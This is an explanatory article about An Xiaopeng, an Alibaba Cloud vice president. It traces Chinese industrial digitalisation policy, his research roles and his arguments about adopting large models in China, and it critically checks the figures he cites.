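# An Xiaopeng: from Chinese industrial policy research to Alibaba

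## Education and work in state industrial research

An Xiaopeng (安筱鹏) is a Chinese researcher and executive who lectures on how digital technology changes industry. On 1 September 2026, he spoke to some 350 heads of local government bodies and leading firms in Jieyang, Guangdong. Jieyang Daily's *揭阳举办“拥抱云+AI定义的智能时代”专题讲座* (2026) listed him as vice president of Alibaba Cloud Intelligence Group, Alibaba's cloud computing and AI business, and head of its technology research centre.

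### What is known of his early career

An's present position is better documented than his years before Alibaba. Red Star News's *阿里云安筱鹏：抢抓AI变革机遇，赋能成都软件名城提质升级* (2026), a report on an investment conference in Chengdu that July, lists the same two posts. He is not He Xiaopeng, the founder of the carmaker XPeng. He appears to hold a doctorate, since Jieyang Daily calls him 博士, the Chinese title for someone with that degree. The magazine of the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID, 2024) also uses the title in its account of a lecture he gave at the center in March 2024. The field, university and year of the degree are unconfirmed, as are his earlier studies.

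It is unconfirmed whether An ever worked at CCID (赛迪研究院), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), or held any post in MIIT itself, including deputy director-general of its department for informatization and software services (信息化和软件服务业司). CCID's magazine introduced him only by his Alibaba Cloud posts. This is slight evidence against an earlier career at the institute, because a host has some reason to mention that a speaker is a former colleague, but a short lecture notice has little room for old jobs. China Electronics News (2019), a trade newspaper, quoted Li Guanyu as a deputy head of the department in May 2019. This does not settle whether An held the same post, because a department can have several deputies at once, and they change.

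In an interview with China Electronics News (2024), An recalled visiting John Deere, the American maker of farm machinery, seven years earlier. That puts the visit at about 2017, before his time in the cloud business. He described a sprayer that could already tell weeds from crops with the AI of the day. The newspaper introduced him as an executive committee member of the digital policy forum China Info 100, but the capacity in which he made the trip is unconfirmed.

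### The ministry, its institute and their vocabulary

The lecture at CCID was the first in a series on "new industrialization", the current official term for modernising Chinese industry. The policy is older than the term and has its own vocabulary.

Informatization (信息化) means bringing computing and networks into the economy and government, as when a factory replaces paper job cards with a shared database or a tax office takes returns online. The integration of informatization and industrialization (两化融合, roughly "merging the two -izations") is the policy of modernising industry through information technology. Integration requires a firm to change how it works as well as buy computers.

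The official reasons for the policy have shifted somewhat over the years. MIIT's action plan, *信息化和工业化深度融合专项行动计划（2013-2018年）* (2013), opens with the troubles of Chinese industry, including weak core competitiveness, tighter limits on resources and the environment, and rising costs of labour and other inputs, though it also mentions a chance to catch up with other countries. China Electronics News's *加快标准引领 持续做好两化深度融合这篇大文章* (2021), a commentary on the plan for 2021 to 2025, puts the opportunity first. It presents integration as the way to seize a fourth industrial revolution set off by cloud computing, big data, AI and similar technologies. It proposes that flows of information will lead flows of technology, money, skilled people and materials, and so raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. The claim is so general that it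 is hard to test, but the policies that MIIT built on it are more specific.

MIIT was created in 2008. The *Original Source* entry on the ministry, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, places it under the State Council, China's cabinet, and lists its responsibilities as industrial planning, policies and standards, major technical equipment, innovation in communications, and information security. The US-China Business Council's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)* (2020) adds regulation of telecoms, software and electronics manufacturing, and the networks that carry radio and television, as well as oversight of the defence industry. The ministry therefore regulates the companies that write industrial software and sets targets for the factories it hopes will buy it, and it used the policies described below to put pressure on both.

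CCID does research for the ministry and explains the ministry's policies to outsiders. One of its journals, *中国工业和信息化* (2025), lists 18 research institutes within CCID, on subjects including integrated circuits, consumer goods, workplace safety and radio spectrum management. One of them covers informatization and the software industry. According to its magazine, CCID organised nine major research projects in 2023, including a study of what new industrialization means and how to achieve it. Two vice-ministers visited CCID within eight weeks of each other in early 2024. Xin Guobin wanted it to be the ministry's "telescope", spotting problems while they were still small, and Shan Zhongde praised its support for the ministry and its running of MIIT's research centre on new industrialization. A former vice-minister, Su Bo, chairs its academic committee.

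CCID says it also has five newspapers and eleven journals. The staff of China Electronics News belong to its media arm. The core business of Beijing CCID Shutong, a CCID company, is helping firms through digital transformation, so the institute has a commercial stake in the policies it studies. A good deal of the published commentary on MIIT's industrial policy therefore comes from people who work under MIIT. This commentary is a good guide to what the ministry intended, but readers have reason to be more cautious about its judgments of whether a policy worked.

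### A standard for managing integration

A management standard that MIIT spent ten years developing and spreading gives the clearest picture of what integration was supposed to look like inside a firm. Wang Angeng, the head of the ministry's expert committee on the standard, gave its history in an interview, China Electronics News's *两化融合管理体系贯标* (2018). From 2008 MIIT organised assessments of how far Chinese firms had integrated information technology with their business. In these assessments, more integrated firms were more competitive and more profitable. Results improved sharply when a firm passed what the assessors called the stage of integration and improvement (集成提升阶段), where systems begin to work across departments and levels of management. Only about one firm in six had passed it.

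Below that threshold, a firm might have one system for orders in the sales office and another for schedules in the workshop, with somebody copying figures from the first to the second. Wang used a common Chinese phrase, "two skins" (两张皮), to describe information systems that exist alongside a company's management but are never integrated with it. He concluded that the causes were as much strategy, organisation and process as technology. MIIT therefore looked to ISO 9000, the international family of quality management standards, which covers how a firm organises its work but not what it produces.

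The assessments are weaker evidence than Wang claimed. Integration and profit would also be correlated if well-run firms were good at both, or if profitable firms had more money to spend on computers. The jump at the threshold is more suggestive, but the firms above it may be the ones that already had capable managers. Wang headed the committee behind the standard and so was not a neutral judge of whether one was needed.

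MIIT issued its 2017 programme, *2017年两化融合管理体系贯标示范工作实施方案* (2017), to carry out several higher-level documents, including the 2015 industrial strategy Made in China 2025 and the State Council's 2016 guidance on integrating manufacturing with the internet. The ministry wanted each firm to start with its strategy, then identify the lasting competitive advantage the strategy depends on and the new capability that advantage requires. The firm would then change its processes, organisation, technology and use of data together to build that capability.

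An imaginary pump maker wants to win customers by delivering in a week, while its rivals take a month. It can't yet change its production schedule as orders arrive. To do so, it has to get sales, purchasing and the workshop using the same data, and give somebody the authority to rearrange the workshop's day. Software doesn't provide that authority, so a firm that began by choosing software could easily overlook the need for it.

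MIIT planned to pick demonstration cases in each industry from the firms that did this well, draw common solutions from them, and write standards for particular sectors. It expected this to raise output per worker and profit margins.

### The industrial internet, 2017 to 2020

In November 2017 the State Council took its next large step, issuing guidance on the industrial internet, the networks and software platforms that connect machines, factories and suppliers and analyse their data. The council wanted to work on supply and demand together. On the demand side, it aimed to move a million industrial firms "to the cloud", so that they would use computing and software over a network instead of running everything on their own machines.

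An article in China Electronics News (2018) argued that China's advantages were its large market, complete range of industries and strong internet companies, and that the government should use the size of the market to build up the platforms. With many factories using a platform, its developers would find and fix faults quickly, and the better platform would attract more factories. Eventually this cycle would sustain itself and produce a few world-class platforms.

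The difficulty is attracting the first users. The same article conceded that industrial internet platforms were still largely exploratory, and a factory manager has little reason to run production on an immature product for the benefit of later users. An official target can bring in those first users, but it can also bring in firms that open a cloud account only to be counted, and the platform's developers learn nothing from them.

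MIIT put numbers and a date on the first stage in *工业互联网发展行动计划（2018-2020年）* (2018). By the end of 2020 it wanted:

- more than 300,000 industrial firms on the cloud
- more than 300,000 industrial apps, which are programs for particular industrial tasks
- about ten platforms able to serve many industries, alongside regional, sectoral and single-company ones
- about five top-level national nodes for an identification system, with more than two billion registrations

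An identification system gives a part or machine a code, and the nodes let other firms use that code to look up data about the item. If a bearing fails, the customer, the machine's maker and the bearing's maker can all trace it, even though each keeps its records in a different system.

The government set up the special working group on the industrial internet (2018) under its leading group for manufacturing. The working group assigned the drafting of the action plan to three MIIT bodies: the department for informatization and software services, the bureau for information and communications, and the cybersecurity bureau. It assigned tasks to departments, not to named officials. An's part in this plan or in the management standard is unconfirmed.

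For the software department, the platforms were also an outlet for industrial software, because factories that moved to the cloud to meet a target would become customers for it. China Electronics News reported that at a national meeting in Yinchuan in May 2019, Li Guanyu put the 2018 revenue of China's software industry at 6.3 trillion yuan, up 14.2 per cent from the year before, but still called the industry neither large nor strong. Li said that buyers valued hardware above software, developers and users had little contact, and the industry lacked investment and skilled people. His proposed remedies included more support for industrial software and steering firms towards using it on industrial internet platforms.

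The number of platforms has grown. In *加快工业互联网平台高质量发展 全面赋能制造业数智化转型* (2026), CCID's president, Zhang Li, counted more than 340 with some influence and wrote that they reach all 41 of China's major industrial categories. MIIT now aims for more than 450 by 2028, according to Securities Daily's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Industrial Internet Platforms Issued* (2026). These figures measure supply, so a factory in a covered category could use an influential platform and still have gained very little from it.

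### Manufacturers that sell services

Connected machines also change what a manufacturer can sell, because the manufacturer can track a product after it leaves the factory. An reportedly wrote a book on manufacturers that move into services, *制造业服务化路线图* ("A roadmap for the servitization of manufacturing", 2012), but his authorship, the date and the book's argument are unconfirmed.

Gu, Peng and Zhou (2014), in *制造企业服务化转型的商业模式研究*, define servitization as a shift from selling products, or products with added services, to selling packages of product and service in which the service is the main part. For example, instead of selling an engine, with or without a repair contract, a manufacturer could charge for each hour the engine runs and maintain it itself. Breakdowns would then cost the manufacturer money, so it would have a reason to build durable engines and monitor them closely.

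They wanted Chinese firms to make the move because, they argued, most of Chinese manufacturing still relied on production alone and earned little from services. It sat in the lower and middle parts of global supply chains and risked remaining the world's workshop. They used Airbus as their case study and divided its history into three stages according to what the company mainly had to manage: its technology, then its services, then its collaboration with others. Support from senior managers and a network of outside partners drove the company through these stages.

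Airbus is a favourable example because it makes a small number of very expensive machines that stay in use for decades and need constant maintenance, and its airline customers lose money whenever an aircraft stands idle. A kettle maker has none of these advantages. The study shows how one company made the change, but not how many others could profitably do the same.

*服务型制造的政治经济学分析* (2024), by the economists Qi Hao and Li Zhongjin, traces the earliest forms of service-oriented manufacturing to the 1980s. It cites figures showing that about 30 per cent of manufacturers in developed countries, and 58 per cent in the United States, had adopted it by the start of this century. Qi and Li's argument is close to Wang's about the management standard, though it comes from Marxist political economy. Following the economist Lin Gang, they hold that a new tool changes the nature of production only if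 people reorganise their work around it, and they treat service-oriented manufacturing with digital technology as one such reorganisation. Chinese planners had made service-oriented manufacturing a goal well before the paper appeared. Made in China 2025 called for manufacturers to shift from production towards services, and the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 listed service-oriented manufacturing among the ways to upgrade industry.

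## The move to Alibaba Research Institute and Alibaba Cloud

An had joined Alibaba Research Institute (阿里研究院, AliResearch), Alibaba Group's institute for economic and policy research, by March 2021. *中国数字经济互联网之中国特色发展模式*, a study from that month by Bain & Company, AliResearch and the Baidu Development Research Center (2021), lists him on its steering committee as deputy director of AliResearch (阿里研究院副院长). The date he joined and his reason for moving are unconfirmed.

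A 副院长 is a deputy head of an institute, so "deputy dean" and "vice president" are both fair translations. "Vice president" can be confusing, because it also translates 副总裁, the company executive title An later held at Alibaba Cloud. Gao Hongbing, who was head (院长) of AliResearch in 2019, was also a vice president (副总裁) of Alibaba Group, but An's post at the institute did not in itself make him one.

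### What AliResearch does

Alibaba set up the institute in April 2007. The institute says in a joint report on manufacturing (KPMG and AliResearch, 2019) that it offers data, case studies and ideas to researchers and think tanks. It studies consumers, individual firms, supply chains, rural online trade, and the internet's effects on jobs and imports. It also studies rules for online platforms and e-commerce law, in which Alibaba has an obvious interest.

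Its publications are correspondingly mixed. In January 2019 alone, it issued a report on online sales of new products and the fourth report in a series on the digital economy. It also built an index of countries' digital development with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Yang (2019) presented the index in Guangzhou that May, in *Three Modes of the Digital Transformation*. Three of the index's five components are infrastructure, research and consumption. Infrastructure covers the price and quality of networks and how many people use them, research counts patents and highly cited papers, and consumption includes social networks and online shopping.

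AliResearch has since added AI policy to its work. A University of Hong Kong speaker profile lists Fu Hongyu as director of two AliResearch centres, one for AI governance and one for the data economy. Fu's reports include *AI Security as A Global Public Good* and *Generative AI Development and Governance*. Fu is also head researcher for Alibaba's science and technology ethics committee and helped write an expert draft of a Chinese AI law.

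AliResearch's position resembles CCID's because it studies digital business while belonging to a company that sells digital services. Both have access to material that outsiders would struggle to get, but they also have reasons to reach favorable conclusions.

The 2021 study shows the difficulty. Bain, AliResearch and Baidu's centre attributed the rapid digitisation of some companies in China to a "platform development model with Chinese characteristics", in which an internet company brings buyers and suppliers together, lets data pass between them, supplies technology suited to the local market, and helps run its clients' operations. Bestore, a snack company, used Alibaba to connect with more than 260 suppliers and halved its supply chain's response time. L'Oréal combined Alibaba's shopping data with its own to divide customers into eight groups, and its advertisements drew 50 to 100 per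 cent more clicks than the market average.

These are respectable results, but the research team set out to study firms that were already doing well, so a company that joined a platform, paid for its services and gained nothing would not have been in the sample. The companies in the case studies also helped to write them, and Bain did not independently verify the financial information. Two of the three organisations behind the study belong to platform companies. The cases are much more useful for seeing what a platform can do for a large brand than for estimating its usual effect.

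An supervised the study. AliResearch's author was Zhang Qingchun, head of its digital business research centre, so the study is evidence of An's position and of work he oversaw, but not of his own writing.

### The book on digital transformation

An's own book on the subject, *重构：数字化转型的逻辑* ("Reconstruction: the logic of digital transformation"), came out in March 2019 from the Publishing House of Electronics Industry. What the book argues overall is unconfirmed, but one of its industrial examples is better documented. KPMG and AliResearch used the example a month later and credited their diagram of it to the book and to KPMG.

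The example is a boiler at Hengyi Petrochemical, a large maker of synthetic fibres that was spending several hundred million yuan a year on coal. Too little air in a boiler leaves some of the coal unburnt, and too much carries heat out through the chimney. The best amount changes with the quality of the coal and the factory's demand for steam, so operators have to keep adjusting it. Experienced operators learn to judge this, but Hengyi wanted a model that could do it better.

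Engineers began with hundreds of variables and picked the dozen or so that most affected energy use, such as air supply, amount of fuel, steam pressure and oxygen level. They then collected past readings of these variables and the energy used at the time.

The engineers used the physics of combustion to work out roughly how each variable should affect energy use, including the direction of the effect, the shape of the curve and its limits. They then used statistical methods to fit this outline to past readings, which supplied the numbers that theory does not determine. The physics keeps the model from learning relationships that cannot hold in a real boiler.

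Once such a model is running, new readings continue to refine it. People in the plant can use it to learn what has happened, why, what will happen next, and what to do about it. An alarm shows only what has happened. The output worth the most money is a recommendation about what to do, such as changing the air supply.

The model can give its recommendation to an operator, who decides whether to follow it, or it can send new settings straight to the controls. KPMG and AliResearch considered direct control suitable for fairly simple processes with little outside disturbance. Most companies at the time kept a person involved in the decision.

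Hengyi's coal consumption fell by about 4 per cent and its steam output rose by about 3 per cent, saving more than 10 million yuan a year. These figures are consistent with one another, since a 4 per cent saving worth 10 million yuan implies a coal bill of about 250 million. It is harder to attribute the gains to the model alone, because KPMG and AliResearch give no comparison with a similar boiler that ran without it, and a change in the coal or the factory's workload could also move consumption by a few per cent.

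Hengyi could improve its boiler without the changes in strategy and organisation set out in MIIT's management standard. This makes the boiler a good first project, but improving it is only weak evidence that a whole company can transform itself.

### A revolution in tools and a revolution in decisions

In the report that borrowed the boiler example, KPMG and AliResearch argue more broadly that manufacturing had for centuries combined traditional tools with decisions based on experience, and that data, computing power and algorithms were changing both. Sensors and machines supply the data, and cloud computing or smaller computers near the machines process it. Algorithms, including AI and models of physical processes like Hengyi's, find patterns in the data and recommend what to do.

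The revolution in tools is automation. It includes machines that replace physical labour, such as robots and self-driving carts, and software that speeds up mental work, such as computer-aided design. The revolution in decisions concerns what to make, how to make it and when to repair the equipment. A computer-controlled lathe can cut a part faster than a hand-operated one, but somebody still has to decide how many parts to cut, and the extra speed doesn't help if the factory makes ten thousand parts that nobody wants.

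KPMG and AliResearch describe the two revolutions as happening together in smart manufacturing and expect them to merge, so that a firm will move from improving single decisions to improving its operations as a whole. They describe a sequence only in their longer history of technology, in which earlier technology mainly improved tools and the new technology also improves decisions.

An's boiler example is almost entirely about decision-making, since Hengyi kept the equipment and changed how it chose the settings. In that respect it fits the joint report well. It also shows that the revolution was still modest. KPMG and AliResearch expected algorithms to go from assisting human decisions to replacing them, but they reported that most factories were using the models for advice.

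The report differs most from MIIT's programmes in starting with the shopper instead of the factory. KPMG and AliResearch pointed out that China had more than 600 million online shoppers, while only 25 per cent of its factories were digital, compared with 46 per cent in Europe and 54 per cent in the United States. They proposed extending digital methods from shops, which Alibaba already ran, back to suppliers and factories.

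Tao Factory (淘工厂), an Alibaba platform started in 2013, shows how this could work. Clothing factories tell the platform what they make, how many workers they have and how much capacity is free. Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, post orders that are often too small to interest a factory. The platform groups similar orders so that together they can make up a batch worth producing. It then proposes a factory, which decides whether to accept.

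This is a better way to attract first users than an official target for moving firms to the cloud. A factory that reports its spare capacity may get an order as a result, so it has a reason to keep the information accurate. But this approach depends on a marketplace with many small sellers who have similar needs, which exists for clothing but not for industrial boilers.

Four of the report's six cases involve an Alibaba platform or the "industrial brain" (工业大脑), which combines cloud computing, data, machine intelligence and expert knowledge. Alibaba Cloud's research centre had published a white paper on it. The four include Hengyi and Trina Solar, which narrowed more than a thousand production variables to 30 and, within five months, raised its share of top-grade solar cells by 7 per cent. The report gives no example of an industrial brain that failed, though one would have been more useful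 to a manufacturer weighing the cost.

An's name appears in the report only in the citation of his book, not in the lists of authors and steering committee members or in the acknowledgements. One author, a deputy head of AliResearch, is listed only as 晓坪 (Xiaoping), with no obvious surname. The characters differ from An's given name, 筱鹏, and nothing identifies the two as the same person. An's absence does not show that he was working elsewhere in April 2019, since an institute can publish a report without involving all its senior staff.

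### China Info 100

An also sits on the executive committee of the China Informatization 100 Forum (中国信息化百人会), or China Info 100, a body outside Alibaba that brings together officials, scholars and executives to discuss digital policy. The committee's duties, the date he joined it and the names of the forum's other members are unconfirmed.

*Software Industry Boom Serves as a Barometer* (An, 2025), the English version of a speech he gave in 2025, gives the forum a slightly different name. Peking University's BiMBA business school published it that June with a note describing him as an executive committee member of the "China Informatization Society". This is probably the same forum, since his role is the same and the Chinese name translates roughly as "China informatization hundred-person society", which a translator may have shortened. The identification is unconfirmed.

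The forum matters to his career because it gives him a platform in policy discussions that does not depend on his employer. But he holds the seat while working as an executive at a company that sells cloud computing and AI, so he is not independent of that company, and both affiliations are relevant when he recommends that industry buy more of these products.

### The change to Alibaba Cloud

An moved to Alibaba Cloud between March 2021, when he was still at AliResearch, and March 2024, when CCID's magazine introduced him by his Alibaba Cloud positions. The exact date and the reason are unconfirmed. The note to his 2025 speech gives his title as vice president.

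"Vice president of Alibaba Research Institute" is therefore a former title, though it is easy to mistake for his current one because he is still a vice president and still works for Alibaba.

An's new employer sells to the kind of companies he had previously studied. AliResearch writes about companies that digitise, and Alibaba Cloud sells them the technology to do it. Lin Qingxuan, a Chinese cosmetics brand in the 2021 study by Bain and its partners, moved all its systems, including purchasing, to Alibaba Cloud. It also connected data from its shops, payments and online sales, and could then follow its stock from production to delivery.

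He has also kept a research post. In July 2026 Red Star News called him director of 阿里云科研中心, and in September Jieyang Daily used a longer name, 阿里云科技研究中心, which can reasonably be translated as "Alibaba Cloud technology research centre". Both names probably refer to the same centre, since 科研 is a common contraction for scientific research and a reporter could easily have shortened the longer name.

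The function of An's centre is unconfirmed. Its name could suit a laboratory that develops new technology or an office that studies how customers use it. The body called Alibaba Cloud research centre (阿里云研究中心) in 2019 was closer to the second. KPMG and AliResearch thanked three of its staff, all with job titles in strategy, and its white paper dealt with using AI in factories. No link between the two centres is confirmed, but if An's grew out of the earlier one, his work may have changed less than the change of employer suggests.

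## His account of large models and industry

An's fullest published statement on AI is the 2025 speech that BiMBA published. It is about large models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and usable for many tasks, such as Alibaba's Qwen. The English version is short and has mistakes. For instance, it gives GPT-3, a 2020 model, as an example of a model built for reasoning. The longer Chinese text, in a collection from Peking University (2026), correctly has OpenAI's o3 instead. It also names his forum as 中国信息化百人会, which confirms that the English version's "China Informatization Society" is China Info 100. The Chinese text is the better guide to what he argued and contains most of his reasons.

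### Three revolutions and five kinds of model

An described three revolutions. The one in computing is a shift from central processing units (CPUs) to graphics processing units (GPUs). Ordinary software runs on CPUs, which carry out a few streams of instructions very quickly, while large models run mostly on GPUs, which do thousands of simple calculations at the same time. An expects storage, networks, databases and applications to change too.

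The revolution in cognitive collaboration is that people now go to a computer for an answer or a solution, whereas the internet mainly matched them with information. The revolution in human-computer interaction is that they can ask in ordinary language, without having to know a programming language as they did forty or fifty years ago.

He had already described these revolutions in a 2024 talk. Peking University (2026) published an edited version that he had not confirmed. One example in the talk combines the last two revolutions. Google's RT-2 robot was told to pick up the extinct animal on a table, and it picked up the right toy. Nobody had to write code for the request, and the robot had to work out which toy was meant.

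An also sorted large models into five kinds. He compared language models such as ChatGPT to humanities students, reasoning models to science students at doctoral level, and multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, to artistic students. He compared models that control robots and self-driving cars to athletes with brains, and scientific models to scientists of Nobel Prize standard.

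He used these categories to compare countries. He said China's lag behind the United States in basic language models had shrunk from a year to four months. He also said the gap in reasoning models was closing quickly and that Chinese models were very good at understanding and generating images.

The categories overlap, since developers make reasoning models by training language models further, as An noted. They are also merging. Beijing Business Today (2026), in *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款*, reported that the Alibaba executive Zheng Bo predicted that within three years a single model would generate images, video and music and also understand the world. An's remark that models still trailed people at olympiad mathematics was soon out of date. In July 2025, the month after BiMBA published the speech, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad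 problems.

### The 25th general-purpose technology

An called large models the world's 25th general-purpose technology, a term for technologies that spread through most of the economy and change how people work. He named electricity, railways, the steam engine and printing among the earlier 24 but gave no source for the count. The count matches a list in *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. That list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology and includes all four of his examples.

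Another economist could easily arrive at a different total. The list already includes the computer and the internet, so large models are the 25th entry only if they count as separate from computers. It also includes lean production, which is a way of running a factory, and nanotechnology, whose large economic effects were still in the future when the book came out.

An's four conditions for a general-purpose technology are more useful than his count. The technology has to spread into many fields, raise productive efficiency, complement existing technologies, and change the relations of production and the way people organise their work. By mid-2025 large models clearly met the first condition and probably the third, but the fourth was still mostly a forecast.

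The history of factory electrification shows how long the fourth can take. According to the economic historian Paul David, American factories gained little when they first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Wang Angeng described a version of the same problem when he complained about information systems that never become part of a company's management.

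If large models belong in this class, the inventor of the technology may not be the main winner. Huang Yiping, dean of Peking University's National School of Development, made this point in a graduation address in the same university collection. He said that in past revolutions of this kind, the countries that gained most were often those that applied the technology faster and better.

### Why China may fall behind in using AI

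An's main argument was that China was catching up with the United States in supplying models but falling further behind in using them. He compared applying AI to scoring in football, with the model as the defender, hardware in midfield and software as the striker. Defenders sometimes score, but a team normally relies on its strikers. He would therefore take a boom in the software industry as the real start of the large-model era, and he trusted the market more than model rankings.

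He attributed China's weakness to a fragmented business market and to firms' preference for private deployment, which means running a model on their own machines instead of through a shared cloud service. In the 2024 talk he had blamed part of the fragmentation on companies whose many subsidiaries have subsidiaries of their own. He also complained that connections distort competition and that the market has become like salty soil, in which small firms struggle to grow.

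Suppose a software company sells to twenty subsidiaries of a steel group, and each wants its own installation. The company has to set up and maintain twenty versions, and an improvement it makes for one customer doesn't automatically reach the others. With a shared service, it would make each improvement once. Its costs would grow more slowly than its sales, and it could spend the savings on improving the product.

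An called the likely result the Galapagos effect, after the islands where Darwin found species that had evolved in isolation. Products that suit a closed home market may fail as soon as they meet outside competition. He cited as a precedent China's SaaS industry, which rents out software over the internet. He said in 2024 that investors had expected a lot from it ten years earlier, but that it had not produced globally competitive companies. Chinese mobile internet firms, by contrast, started behind, learned openly from others and overtook them in several fields.

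The SaaS precedent is the best evidence he offered because its outcome is known, though its cause is less certain. Liu Yan, chief executive of the investment and services company Shengjing, argued in the same collection that Chinese customers would rather pay for results than for tools. Liu's example was a maker of self-driving mining trucks. Selling and maintaining one truck brings in about a million yuan over ten years, while using it to move earth for a mine brings in two to three million a year, before running costs. If Liu is right, unifying the market would not be enough, and software companies would also have to change what they charge for. Cheaper labour could also be a cause, since software that saves an hour of work is worth less where wages are lower.

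An praised Rolling AI, a Shanghai company that builds its products around AI and delivers "AI employees" to finance, legal or research departments. He thought such companies could charge for results, whereas older software sellers charge by user or feature.

His case against private deployment is weaker. In *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, found that machines with a preinstalled large model were spreading through government, health care, finance, manufacturing and energy, and credited them with making AI easier to adopt. A hospital that can't send patient records outside might otherwise use no model at all. Private deployment could therefore add users while holding back software companies, and An considered only the second effect.

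Alibaba Cloud sells the shared services that he recommends. *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026) covers chips, cloud infrastructure, models and agents. But Alibaba's interests are mixed, because cloud companies also sell machines for private deployment, and its open models, which anyone can download, make it easier for firms to run AI on their own premises.

### Checking his figures

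An supported the claim of a widening gap with these figures:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $13 billion a year from Microsoft's Copilot, and $7 billion in 2024 from several model companies | about a hundredth of the US level |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $100 billion | $9 billion |
| New AI companies | 1,000 | 98 |
| AI "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion) | 27, worth $2 billion each on average | fewer |

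The $13 billion that An attributes to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, is the annual revenue rate of the company's whole AI business, which also sells computing power and access to models through Microsoft's cloud. In its results of 29 January 2025, Microsoft reported that this rate had passed $13 billion, up 175 per cent on the year before. The error is in both language versions of the speech, and it helps his argument because it counts cloud revenue as software revenue.

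The sources of the $7 billion figure and the hundred-to-one ratio are unconfirmed. Adding the two American figures would also count some money twice, since OpenAI was paying Microsoft for computing. A fair comparison would need to include the AI revenue of Alibaba Cloud and its Chinese competitors.

The investment and company figures are much better supported. Stanford University's AI Index 2025 put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. It counted 1,073 newly funded AI companies in the United States and 98 in China. These companies were not necessarily new. The investment figures exclude government funds, which are important in Chinese technology.

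The unicorn figure can't cover the whole American industry. Twenty-seven companies at $2 billion each come to $54 billion, but investors had valued OpenAI alone at $157 billion in October 2024. Elsewhere in the Chinese text, An put American investment in large models in 2024 at $320 billion, more than three times the figure in the table. The $320 billion is close to what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend on all their capital projects in 2025, so he may have confused the two.

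Even the correct figures don't establish his main claim. Investment and the number of funded start-ups measure how much money goes into companies, and a well-funded company can have very few customers. Nearly all the figures also come from a single year, so they show a large gap between the two countries but can't show that it is widening.

### Chengdu and Jieyang, 2026

An had told his 2025 audience that software was shifting its focus from people to AI. In July 2026, Red Star News reported, he said in Chengdu that Alibaba Cloud would make the same shift, from software that serves people to serving AI. He wanted it to help rebuild software, support companies built around AI, make model use cheaper and supply infrastructure for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

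Yang Xinjun, the head of Alibaba Cloud's database business, gave an example at the company's forum in Shanghai the same month. According to Zhao, in *阿里云WAIC论坛*, Yang said that customers had created about 40,000 databases of one common type in five years, and that agents had then created about 120,000 in a few months. An agent may set up a database for a single job and abandon it, so the number of databases is a poor measure of value, but it explains why a cloud company would design its products for agents.

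In Jieyang in September, An again described the three revolutions, this time to local officials and managers, and added the idea of a "super agent". According to Jieyang Daily, he argued that people will share, customise and combine AI skills, and that the combinations will multiply what one worker can do. A skill is a package of instructions and tools for a particular task. A clerk at an exporting factory might combine a skill for customs forms with one for writing to foreign buyers, and adapt a third to the firm's own price list.

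The newspaper called the increase "exponential", which is too strong without evidence. Errors also accumulate when skills are combined. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. The clerk would still have to check the result or build checks into the process.

The emphasis had changed since 2025. Neither newspaper reported anything about fragmented markets, private deployment or the gap with the United States. But both reports are short, and a host city's investment conference is an awkward place to criticise the Chinese market.

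### The adoption argument against the 2026 evidence

An argued in 2025 that demand-side conditions mattered more than further attention to chips and models. Policy moved in that direction later that year, when the State Council issued its "AI Plus" guidance. The guidance calls for deep integration of AI with every sector, according to a Bank of China study of AI in Chinese and American industry (Xu, 2025).

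Use of AI models has grown. At the Shanghai forum, Sheng Lei of the State Information Center said that China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, had passed 140 trillion. That is about 100,000 tokens a day per person, far more than people could type or read, so most of it must be machines processing text without anyone reading it. This fits An's claim that AI is becoming a main user of software, but the token count does not measure how much useful work the machines did.

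Full Truck Alliance, which matches lorry drivers with loads, said that the share of drivers using its agent had risen from 15 to 35 per cent. Zhuang (2026) reported in *“AI能生成什么”转向“AI能交付什么”* that the insurer Ping An's work with Alibaba used more than 300 billion tokens a day. Both are large customers that Alibaba chose to publicise.

Beijing Business Today put Alibaba's revenue from "AI cloud and computing services" at about 48.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent. As with Copilot, the label needs care, because the figure appears to include ordinary storage and databases as well as AI. Alibaba's whole cloud business took in 33.4 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025, and a 45 per cent rise from that gives 48.4 billion. Even so, growth had sped up from 26 per cent a year earlier, which is also hard to reconcile with customers refusing to use shared services.

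An's judgement about the supply of models has held up well. Li (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, placed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in the same leading group as the strongest Claude and GPT models on the Artificial Analysis index. There is also still some support for his worry about applications. Reviewing Alibaba's September conference, Beijing Business Today concluded that the company had a full range of AI products but no hit, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that the defining product of the new era had not yet appeared.

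It is unconfirmed whether the gap in AI use is still widening. Comparing token counts would require equivalent American figures. An's revenue figures could exaggerate the gap, because a Chinese firm could use as much AI as an American one and pay far less for it. In September 2026, Alibaba announced cuts of up to 95 per cent in some of its model prices.

### Risk and governance

An has published little about the dangers of AI. He came closest to the subject in the 2024 talk, where he compared large models with the simulations Boeing used to design its 777 airliner. Boeing's engineers understood the physics they were simulating. Scientists could not fully explain how large models work, he said, but this did not stop the models from creating value.

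That is true, but it omits a protection that users lose. The physics built into the model of Hengyi's boiler limited what the model could learn. A large model that can change a factory's settings has no such limits unless the factory's engineers add them.

In 2024 An warned that GPT-4 might replace Chinese programmers who earned less than 30,000 yuan a month, and reported that one state-owned company had halved its 600 million yuan budget for outsourced software. In the 2025 speech he said that deciding who manages digital workers would become a complicated problem, but he proposed no rules for it.

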